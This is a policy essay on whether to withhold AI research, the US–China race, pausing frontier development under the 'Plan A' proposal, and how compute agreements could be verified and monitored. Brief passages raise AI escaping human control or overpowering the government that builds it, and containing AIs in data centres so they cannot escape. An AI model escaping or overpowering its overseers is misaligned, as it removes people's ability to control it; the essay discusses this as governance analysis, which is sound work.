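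Reviewers of frontier AI also have few producers to persuade, as long as they review only the most capable models. Once students and small companies can afford to use a method, as happened with GPT-2's within months, reviewers have to persuade far more people.

Shared aims are harder to find in AI. American physicists in 1940 mostly feared Germany more than they feared losing credit, and their credit was fairly easy to protect. Breit promised to publish their papers later with the original dates, and Szilard wanted extra pay for young scientists who had not yet made a name. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar protection for AI researchers, a private archive that records when each finding was made. But AI companies compete for customers as well as credit. They already have a commercial reason to keep their best methods secret, so review would add most when they want to release something,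 usually a model that customers will pay for.

It would also need a judge that competing companies trust with their secrets. No company is likely to show an unreleased model to a panel of its rivals, and the order that cut off Europe's cybersecurity agency gives foreign users a reason to distrust a panel run by the American government. The outside evaluators Amodei wants inside every frontier company might be more widely accepted. To do what Breit's committee did, they would also need companies to hold back models on their advice.

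## Does withholding AI research reduce danger or add to it?

People withhold AI research either to keep dangerous abilities from those who would misuse them or to slow the whole field down. These aims often require withholding different research. A report on how a model broke into a web browser could help criminals but would hardly speed up AI research. Every rival lab would adopt a cheaper way to train models, which most criminals couldn't use. The case for withholding is much stronger when the aim is to prevent misuse, but even then it depends on whether defenders could have used the same information.

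### When publication helps attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) expect published research to most help attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who these people are depends on what a lab publishes. A new idea helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, code helps less skilled programmers, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

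Defenders gain from published information only if it is new to them, someone can find a fix, and the fix reaches everyone who needs it. This usually works with software, because programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks and computers install the repair automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so publishing it after the software's maker has had time to respond tends to help defenders.

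In other fields, knowing how to create a threat does less to help people defend against it. Knowing how to make a dangerous virus doesn't tell anyone how to make a vaccine, and for some viruses, such as HIV, scientists have been unable to make one. Nuclear research helps defenders even less, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Misuse of AI is often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can stop them from doing so. Detectors of AI output can also help attackers. Grover is a model that writes fake news so that researchers can study it. Its developers used a detector to remove the articles it could recognise, and the remaining articles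 were harder to detect. An attacker with the detector could do the same.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more harm than good to security, and that such publications are more common in AI than in computer security. They worry that AI researchers have borrowed arguments for openness from computer security without checking whether they apply to AI. But they leave out the benefits of publication to science and the economy, so their conclusion is not enough on its own to justify secrecy.

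AI may now be weakening the argument for openness about software too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. If attackers can do this cheaply, developers need to get a fix to users before they publish it, or at least at the same time.

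### Openness and the race

Keeping methods secret might slow the field, but it might also help a company in a race keep its lead. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that openness about science and code would, in the short term, let more people use existing methods at little cost, which he expects to be good overall. In the longer term, forcing companies to share their ideas could make research less profitable and so reduce how much they invest in it, but it would also save them from duplicating one another's work. Bostrom is unsure whether this would speed AI up or slow it down.

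He is more worried about the final stage before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, only differences in chips and data keep a leader ahead. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first. If openness has cut the lead to one month, a developer who stops for six months will lose the lead, perhaps to somebody less careful. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs more slowly than an unsafe one. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

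However, openness has the advantage of making a monopoly on advanced AI less likely. Developers would also have less reason to put speed before safety if they trusted one another to share the benefits. Bostrom still thinks that losing the option to pause is an important disadvantage.

Gan's race model leads to a nearly opposite conclusion. In the model, a common rule would stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. The three labs would slow to the same 69-month pace, without anyone setting a speed limit, if they all published every capability finding at once.

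Gan argues that labs gain no competitive advantage from speed when they share every finding. Extra research by one lab brings the arrival date forward equally for all of them, so each has a one-in-three chance of winning the commercial prize however much research it does.

The second step corrects an imbalance in the ordinary race, where a lab gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger it adds. When all three labs share their findings, one lab's extra research brings the common arrival date forward by only a third as much as if all three had made the same effort, and it adds a third as much danger. Because benefit and danger shrink in the same proportion, the lab weighs them as a common rule would.

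This requires complete and immediate publication. Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short:

- Labs publish late. With Gan's figures, a six-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.6, so part of the contest returns.
- They keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too, and the model leaves them out.

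If all the other labs published everything, a lab that kept one good finding to itself would be ahead of them. Someone would therefore have to check that no lab was hiding findings, which could be as hard as checking how fast their research was progressing.

Gan's model also gives labs equal compute, which real developers don't have. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If all methods were published, the company with the most chips could still pull ahead, so developers might compete even harder for funding than they now do for ideas.

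Bostrom and Gan disagree largely because they assume different competitors. Gan assumes three labs that are equally averse to catastrophe, and no way for a newcomer to join. Bostrom worries about the least careful of many developers. His argument fits the present better, because labs now publish some of their findings, often late. That helps followers catch up but leaves every lab with a reason to race.

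### Why Plan A would make research public

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 (reported in Axios' *First look*, July 2026). It proposes "total research transparency", under which frontier developers would publish nearly all their methods, code and experiments. Model weights would stay locked inside data centres, so outsiders could learn how developers built a model without being able to take it.

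Under Plan A, American and Chinese regulators would ban research directions they thought egregiously dangerous. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that all the evidence behind a decision to ban a training method would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work. The main purpose of this openness is to help people make better decisions about safety. Today, the people who know most about a method usually work for the company that wants to use it.

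Publication would also give companies less reason to look for better algorithms, since their rivals would see any advance immediately. This is the first step of Gan's argument. Plan A doesn't rely on this effect alone, because the two governments would also limit algorithmic progress directly. Including China addresses one of the gaps in Gan's result, though a secret project could still use what others published.

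A critic in the online discussion of the plan thinks its approach is backwards, because researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, making limits on large data centres useless. The critic points out that Google's researchers published the transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success. The critic would instead restrict advanced methods to researchers with security clearances and place Chinese and American observers in each other's labs.

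The AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions on speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI's risks. Another participant asked what would happen if a lab did discover the efficient algorithm. Both governments would know about it, and each could run it in secret. The critic conceded that this would be very bad but still valued the delay.

The evidence that algorithmic gains have depended heavily on scale makes the critic's scenario less likely but doesn't rule it out. Nobody could take the algorithm back once it was public. This scenario seems to be the most serious objection to Plan A's rule.

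### The least cautious holder decides

Secrecy is fragile when several people hold the same secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, suppose that everyone who could publish a discovery wants what is best for the world. Each of them estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and the estimates contain random errors. If publication would be harmful, it takes only one person who is too optimistic to release it. The chance of this is

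1 − (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of holders and p is the chance that any one of them wrongly thinks publication would be good. In one example the typical error is as large as the harm itself, which makes p about 16%. The chance of release is then about 50% with four holders and 82% with ten.

In the late 1970s, people believed only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it. They knew this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought it more important to end the secrecy that kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite.

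Bostrom and colleagues suggest a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each release the same research should be more reluctant to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They could discuss the decision together, defer to the group, or require a larger expected benefit when more people hold the research. The problem is probably worse for AI companies than in Bostrom and colleagues' model, because companies also have commercial reasons to release things.

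The curse works in reverse if any one person can block a release, because the most pessimistic person then decides and useful research stays secret. A company that requires several approvals for each paper, as Google DeepMind reportedly does, runs that risk. When publication would do good, it helps that one bold person can publish without the others' agreement. *The Progressive*'s decision to publish may not have been a mistake, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle.

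### How long do secrets last?

Even if everyone who makes a discovery withholds it, somebody else may make the same discovery. Early in 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and many people on social media called it a cheap alternative. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* notes that there is no suggestion of copying. Nobody develops such a model in a week, so Z.ai must already have been close to a similar result.

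Comments on social media are weak evidence that two models are equally good, but broader measurements also show small gaps. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October it put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, rivals work out a leader's main advances and reproduce them, and the time open models take to catch up has halved with each new generation.

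These figures show how quickly rivals match a model's performance, which they can do without rediscovering its methods. Some use distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. A lab that keeps its model private gives rivals no answers to train on and less to reverse-engineer, so its secrets should last longer, but nobody outside the lab would be able to use the model.

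Researchers often conclude that they may as well publish, since somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. If four labs each publish because they expect the other three to, they make their own prediction come true.

### What secrecy costs

The biggest drawback of withholding research is probably that outsiders can't check whether a model is safe. Bostrom argues that developers can more easily fool themselves about safety than about capability, because capability is easier to test objectively. Outsiders would correct some of that optimism, and they may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about improving one company's product. The heavy redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show how far outside scrutiny falls short of such a check.

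Secrecy also does nothing to stop accidents inside the company that keeps the secret. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the July 2026 incident at OpenAI didn't involve open weights. The longer companies keep their most capable models to themselves, the less governments and the public know about what they need to prepare for.

Smaller groups lose the most when research is closed. If every developer had to make every discovery itself, Bostrom expects that a large group's chance of winning the race would grow faster than its size. Fewer serious competitors might race less intensely, but fewer groups would also control powerful AI.

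Companies may withhold safety findings along with other research, as Google DeepMind reportedly has. A rule that let companies keep dangerous findings secret would give them a respectable excuse to hide embarrassing ones, unless an independent reviewer could see what they withheld.

### The 2026 dispute over open models

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as American frontier models. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 companies published an open letter against restrictions (Fortune, 2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

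Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of the weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace. But the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that openness would let many more researchers find flaws and develop safeguards, as it has with open-source software.

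Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. In a reply on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thinks banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses.

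Amodei disagrees with the letter about defence. Developers can't easily put safeguards on open models or monitor their use, and he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before developers release any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He accepts that China would have to take part for this to work.

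Both sides have commercial interests. Critics quoted by The Next Web attribute Anthropic's position to its business of selling access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones. Amodei has the stronger argument about biology. The letter makes the comparison with open-source software that Shevlane and Dafoe warned against, and the comparison is least convincing where problems can't be fixed quickly. But the signatories are right that closed models also need outside scrutiny, which Amodei partly concedes by proposing testing.

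The dispute is mostly about misuse and less about how fast frontier AI advances. Weights let people run and adapt a model, but they don't reveal everything about how its developer trained it. A company can therefore support both open weights and pacing, as OpenAI does, though open models close to the frontier still make it harder for a leading developer to pause.

### Which results are worth withholding?

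The strongest candidates for withholding are results that would let many more people cause severe harm before anyone could prepare a defence, such as instructions for making dangerous pathogens and the weights of models that can supply those instructions. A few months of secrecy won't give defenders enough time to develop and distribute vaccines, so these results may need to stay restricted for years, with access for people working on defence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes assessing each model's risks to decide how open it should be, which makes more sense than one rule for every model.

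For software flaws, a short delay is usually enough, but it should last until users have installed the repair.

It is harder to decide whether to withhold general methods for building more capable AI. Bostrom thinks publishing them does little harm while dangerous AI is still far off, because the information would have spread by then anyway. That reasoning no longer applies to methods for automating AI research. Withholding these is worthwhile if the leading developer will use its lead to work on safety, but it does little for the public if the developer uses the time to get further ahead. Publishing everything could work better under an agreement like Plan A's, but only if the agreement covers every serious competitor and someone can check that they comply.

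Developers should normally publish safety methods and evidence of their own models' failures, with exceptions such as a detector that attackers could practise evading. Bostrom considers openness about safety methods "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He finds openness about a model's capabilities more mixed, because it helps society prepare but may also spur rivals on. A company could reduce that problem by telling governments and outside evaluators first, without explaining to competitors how it built the model.

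## Would slowing in one country hand the lead to another?

A law that slows American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones. If Chinese developers carried on at full speed, they could catch up and then pull ahead, and the same dangerous systems would arrive under a different government. In June 2026, David Sacks warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead, which he estimated at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He objects mainly to rules. In September, he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and argued that product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Others object to the slowdown itself, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

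In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China will jump ahead if America slows down "absolutely correct". Anthropic describes a future in which authoritarian governments set the rules for AI and use the best models to automate repression. But Amodei concludes that democracies can still slow down by about as much time as they are ahead. On this view, a country can use its lead to work on safety, so the size of the lead and whether anyone can extend it matter a great deal.

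### How large is the American lead?

Analysts usually measure the American lead by how long ago an American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. The Institute for Progress estimates about eight months from past trends, and Lifland and colleagues estimate four to eight. Epoch AI's finding that open models trail closed ones by four months suggests the lower end, since the best open models are mostly Chinese. But Fortune (2026) quotes the summary of Stanford's 2026 report on AI as finding that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead".

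These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Stanford's summary covers research and citations as well as model performance, and China leads on citations. Two models can also have similar scores even if the weaker one came out months later. All the estimates are limited because outsiders can compare only the models they can test. American companies use stronger models internally than they release, so the true gap may be wider, unless Chinese companies do the same.

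Lifland and colleagues also estimate that China would need about a year to close the six-month gap if American developers stopped completely. They expect it to take longer than six months because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and Chinese developers would gradually run out of American work to copy.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan turns this into a formula. Suppose the follower's own research advances it by a fixed amount *a* each month, and copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap G. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

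(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Copying is fast at first and slows as the gap shrinks, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. For a six-month lead to take 12 months to close, copying must account for about 80% of the follower's progress before the halt. For a four-month lead the figure is 94%, and for an eight-month lead 58%.

Nobody has measured that share. Gan infers it from Lifland and colleagues' judgement, so the formula explains the estimate of a year but isn't separate evidence for it. The result also depends on China's own research being very weak. In Gan's main example, China's research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute, while the Institute for Progress thinks China has about a tenth of America's compute. If China used that tenth as well as America would, its own research would run at about 32% of American speed under Gan's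 square-root rule, instead of 13%. Gan gets 9.1 months for a follower at 27% and 7.6 months for one at 42%, so a year may be somewhat optimistic.

### What could a country do alone?

In Gan's example, the leader can halt for 12 months before the follower catches up. It can also slow down without losing its lead if it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which takes about 0.9% of the leader's compute. The common rule that suited Gan's three racing labs would keep them well below that level, and a foreign rival at full speed would overtake them after about 14 months. They would therefore need a deal with the rival to keep their lead through the nearly six-year slowdown.

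A single year could still be very valuable. If both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%, and a 12-month American pause devoted to safety research cuts it to 29%. Both figures assume that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other country, for example by defending against its AI. If the second country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the pause only cuts the probability from 99% to 94%. The benefit of one country slowing alone depends heavily on this assumption, and there is little evidence to judge it by.

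A foreign rival also changes which rules work. When Gan considered American labs alone, a catastrophe became less likely under either a cap on monthly risk or a rule that companies use only older models for AI research. With a rival racing, the cap raises the combined probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and the rule about older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the period, so two countries operate extremely dangerous systems at the same time. Limiting capability research to 5% of compute throughout the period, with 25% for safety, cuts the probability to 41%. A government that plans to act alone should therefore prefer a rule that slows research early.

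Slowing down may also shrink the lead less than the objection assumes. Lifland and colleagues point out that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distill and steal. American companies can't yet protect their model weights from a determined government, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might have it soon afterwards. A country that slowed capability research might even end up further ahead, but only if its companies used the time to improve security quickly.

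Many proposed safety rules would barely slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts their effect on the race at perhaps 1–2%, compared with America's tenfold advantage in compute. This is a good answer to people who cite China as a reason to oppose transparency or testing requirements, but it doesn't help the case for a year-long pause.

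### Buying time with export controls

Export controls could lengthen the lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Ideas and people can move between countries, but only a few factories in the world can make the best chips.

The Institute for Progress estimates that existing controls on chipmaking equipment have given the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI compute. The advantage in compute that each country can use is only about tenfold, because China gets chips in other ways:

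- The American government has approved sales of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200.
- Smugglers bring in restricted ones.
- Foundries in Taiwan and South Korea may be making chips for companies that secretly act for Chinese buyers.
- Chinese developers rent chips abroad. The White House says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips through cloud services in Thailand.

Closing these gaps and tightening the equipment controls could raise the advantage to well over 100-fold, which the institute thinks would add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation might add another seven months, according to an American industry estimate. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic predicts a lead of 12 to 24 months if the US government closes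 the loopholes, and the institute's best case is over two years. Both are hopeful scenarios, and Anthropic would gain commercially from several of the measures.

In Gan's example, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader adds 2.9 months to the time the follower needs to catch up. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. This suggests that better security would delay the follower more than chip controls would, but mostly because Gan assumes that copying drives 81% of the follower's progress. Chip controls also limit copying. The Institute for Progress notes that a company with few chips can train only a small model, and small models learn less from distillation.

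Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US should protect its advantage in AI compute, which is about ninefold, rather than its lead in months. As AI takes over more work, the country with the most chips can run the most AI researchers and experiments, and the most AI workers in its economy and military. On this view, a country that slowed down for a while could speed up again and recover its position.

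Parrack himself considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. An older post by the AI Futures Project estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's advanced chips, and that China as a whole had about the same. If the Chinese government put two thirds of China's share into one project, that project would have 10% of the world's total, not far behind the leading American company. A ninefold national advantage is therefore worth much less if American companies keep competing with one another. Chip controls could also fail. If they did, electricity wouldn't hold China back, since China generated more than twice as much as the United States last year.

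### Is it a race that anyone can win?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. People think winning is essential because they expect superintelligence to overpower any rival, but such an AI might also overpower the government that built it, and racing leaves less time to prevent this.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds the same tension in Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns both that AI may escape human control and that democracies must have it first. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he doubts that a small lead in models would turn into military domination, because so much else matters, including factories, energy and alliances. He also asks how China would react if the United States were about to gain the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

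The argument is persuasive only to people who think losing control is fairly likely. Someone who puts that risk at 1% and fears Chinese domination can consistently want to race. Even someone who fears losing control may prefer that the more careful country build advanced AI first. But the argument does show that both governments should want a joint limit if they take the danger seriously, because neither gains by building AI it can't control.

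In Gan's example, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 80% to 7%, and neither side can safely pause that long alone. The 7% figure again depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the figure is 79%.

### What the two governments have said

When China dismissed pacing as a "Cold War tactic", it was objecting to a plan that would keep America in the lead. We can't infer from this how China would respond to a limit on both countries.

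Axios reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use the dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. The Institute for Progress wants them to draft common guidelines on automated AI research and discuss which verification methods each would accept.

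Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

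So the governments have a way to talk and have made some encouraging remarks, but none of this limits what either country may build. The nearest thing to a written commitment on safety comes from American and Chinese AI companies, which signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But a company's promise can't show whether its government is running a secret project.

### The deal in Plan A

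Plan A is the most detailed proposal for a real limit. The AI Futures Project recommends it but does not predict it will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the plan, explains the agreement, and Gan gives its dates.

1. In 2029, the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips. Few companies can design or make advanced chips, and all of them are in the two countries or in places that depend on them. The governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors check that they do.
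3. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5%.
4. They move these chips into licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can see what the other is doing.
5. Companies go on training better models, up to a limit on capability that both governments raise together. The models are available to the whole world.
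6. In 2035, development pauses at the level of top human experts. The countries use vast numbers of these AIs for safety research, inside data centres designed so that the AIs can't escape.
7. In 2040, if they are confident that the AIs are aligned, they start again.

Each side could also destroy chips the other built after the deal, for example because the chips had remote kill switches or because new data centres were located in third countries. Lifland and colleagues call this "mutually assured compute destruction". If the agreement broke down, neither country could use the chips it had accumulated to race ahead.

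According to Astral Codex Ten, China might agree to a deal because it shares some of the worries about AI and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The deal would be harder to sell in Washington because the United States would be giving up its lead. Plan A avoids this problem by assuming that American leaders make only good decisions, while everybody else behaves realistically. That is a reasonable way to describe a goal, but it takes for granted the agreement of one of the two governments that would have to be persuaded.

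The pause can't last indefinitely. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended it. As chips and algorithms improve, somebody could eventually train a dangerous model on equipment small enough to hide. Either country might also be running a hidden project on the missing 1.5% of chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress, but that depends on nobody finding a much more efficient algorithm.

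Some critics who fear extinction think Plan A allows too much, and would stop research altogether or wait several decades. Another suggestion from the online discussion is to rely mainly on limiting the supply of chips, instead of building many data centres and trying to slow progress in algorithms. One participant thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. It would give up much of the prosperity Plan A is meant to bring, but fewer chips would be available if a race resumed.

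### How could each country check?

An agreement needs a way to check where the chips are and what they are being used for. A country can count new chips as they leave the factory and keep a register of who owns them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require AI chips to have location verification, mainly to prevent smuggling. Governments can look for undeclared data centres using spies, satellite pictures and infrared sensors that pick up heat. The Institute for Progress compares this to how intelligence agencies track nuclear material.

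It is harder to tell what a known data centre is doing. Inspectors especially need to distinguish training from serving customers, because many proposals restrict one and allow the other. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to work in step and exchange large amounts of data. Serving customers involves many smaller, separate jobs whose number rises and falls with demand. These differences show up in power use and network traffic.

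The Institute for Progress describes four ways to use such clues without handing over trade secrets:

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices in the data centre record power draw and similar signals, which indicate the type of work | An operator could disguise one kind of work as another |
| Checks built into chips | Secure hardware confirms certain facts about how somebody used the chip | The owner has the chip and can tamper with it |
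| Spot checks | A trusted system repeats a small sample of the work and compares the results | They cover only work that the operator has declared |
| AI inspectors | An AI examines secret records, reports whether the operator broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped | Both sides must trust the AI |

Spot checks can take little work. If an operator has misdescribed 1% of its jobs, inspectors who repeat 300 jobs chosen at random have a 95% chance of catching at least one false description. But they can't check jobs at a site they don't know about, so counting chips has to come first.

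Training is also hard to distinguish from serving, because companies now do much of it by letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and the attempts look a lot like ordinary use. Lifland and colleagues worry that a company could have an outside customer generate training data and send it back. They would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use, but power meters can't detect violations of these rules.

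### Why agreements have a clock

Gan adds that the longer a pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond to cheating, even if inspections remain equally effective. Suppose both countries pause capability research but continue safety research, and a follower six months behind then resumes in secret. The leader has to notice and restart before the follower catches up. It has 12 months to do so if the cheating starts on the first day of the pause. Because chips keep arriving, a follower that starts cheating later catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

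Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter this. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while one that is caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival starts racing again. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating is worth

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

which falls to 2.5 when p is about 32%. So a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive.

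If monitoring has a constant chance m of exposing the cheat each month, the chance of exposure within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32% requires m = 0.383/w, so halving the time to respond, w, doubles the monitoring needed. Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, which is what it gains from an agreement compared with a race.

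| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 shortly before month 19. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than bear its cost. Plan A's pause is supposed to last much longer, for 60 months.

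Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so month 19 isn't a forecast. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last at least until month 31.8, near the end of the 36-month pause that Gan considers. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If the leader needed two months to restart its research after discovering cheating, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do equal safety research would extend the limit from month 19 to month 25.5, because keeping the agreement would then be safer and so more attractive.

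A one-in-three chance of discovery also seems low for something this dangerous. It would deter cheating only if the other government calculates as Gan's does. A leader who wanted a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time would need monitoring that costs about 5.2 at the outset, more than three times what the agreement is worth to either side in this example.

The threat to resume racing must also be credible. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, which is half the figure in the takeoff model. At the takeoff model's higher risks, the leader would rather let the follower win than resume racing, and the follower knows this. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds for about four months.

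A larger American lead gives the United States longer to respond if the follower cheats. When Gan gives the follower as much compute as the leader, the catch-up time falls to 4.4 months and no agreement can begin at the standard monitoring cost. But a leader that expects to win most of the control in a race will want the deal to reflect that, which gives the follower less reason to keep it. When the leader's share rises from 50% to 55%, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. Export controls could therefore make cheating more tempting even as they give the United States more time to respond to it.

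However, a leader that is overtaken may still finish first. In Gan's example, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader doesn't respond until the 36-month pause ends, the leader still reaches the end of the takeoff period first. This is because the follower has lost its main source of progress, which was copying the leader. How soon the follower overtakes matters most if even a temporary lead would let a country do something irreversible.

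In this argument, the time to respond shrinks only because compute grows, so it would stop shrinking if the agreement also stopped the growth of each country's chip stock. Gan's equations imply that it would stay at about 15 months, longer than the original 12 because a cheating country would gain no chips while catching up. Controlling the supply of new chips, as Plan A proposes, would also help. Gan assumes that a cheating country uses its whole national programme, but a country whose declared chips were under inspection could use only the ones it had hidden. Gan's equations imply that a country with 1.5% of its original chips and no way to get more would need almost three years to catch up, whenever it began. The shrinking response time is therefore a serious problem for an agreement that limits research while chips accumulate without inspection, but a much smaller one if inspectors really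 have found nearly all of the chips.

### What still has to be built

Much therefore depends on cheap, reliable inspection. The Institute for Progress considers none of the four methods mature. Nvidia already sells chips with a security feature called Confidential Computing, but international checks would need a more robust version. Most other promising ideas don't yet have working prototypes. By optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. Astral Codex Ten offers a more confident forecast, that the technology for Plan A could be ready in one or two years, though its author has recommended grants to organisations building it.

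The institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would set deadlines and pay for the work. Researchers first need hardware they are allowed to tamper with and break. A single advanced rack of AI chips can cost over $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. That is a large expense for a university, though tiny compared with what the companies spend on data centres.

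It also proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters, sign mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that someone else cheated. This seems a particularly good idea, because a system that works when everyone cooperates may still fail when a government is trying to defeat it. The consortium would then build a complete data centre to test whether the parts work together at a reasonable price. Project Vela, through which the Pentagon's research agency developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests, is a precedent.

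Until such tools exist, governments could reach a reliable agreement only by crude means: inspecting data centres on a large scale, relying heavily on their intelligence agencies, or shutting data centres down. The institute warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing, since nobody could check a narrower limit. Lifland and colleagues think that if the United States and China had to act without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

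## How could a country enforce limits on its own companies, investors and researchers?

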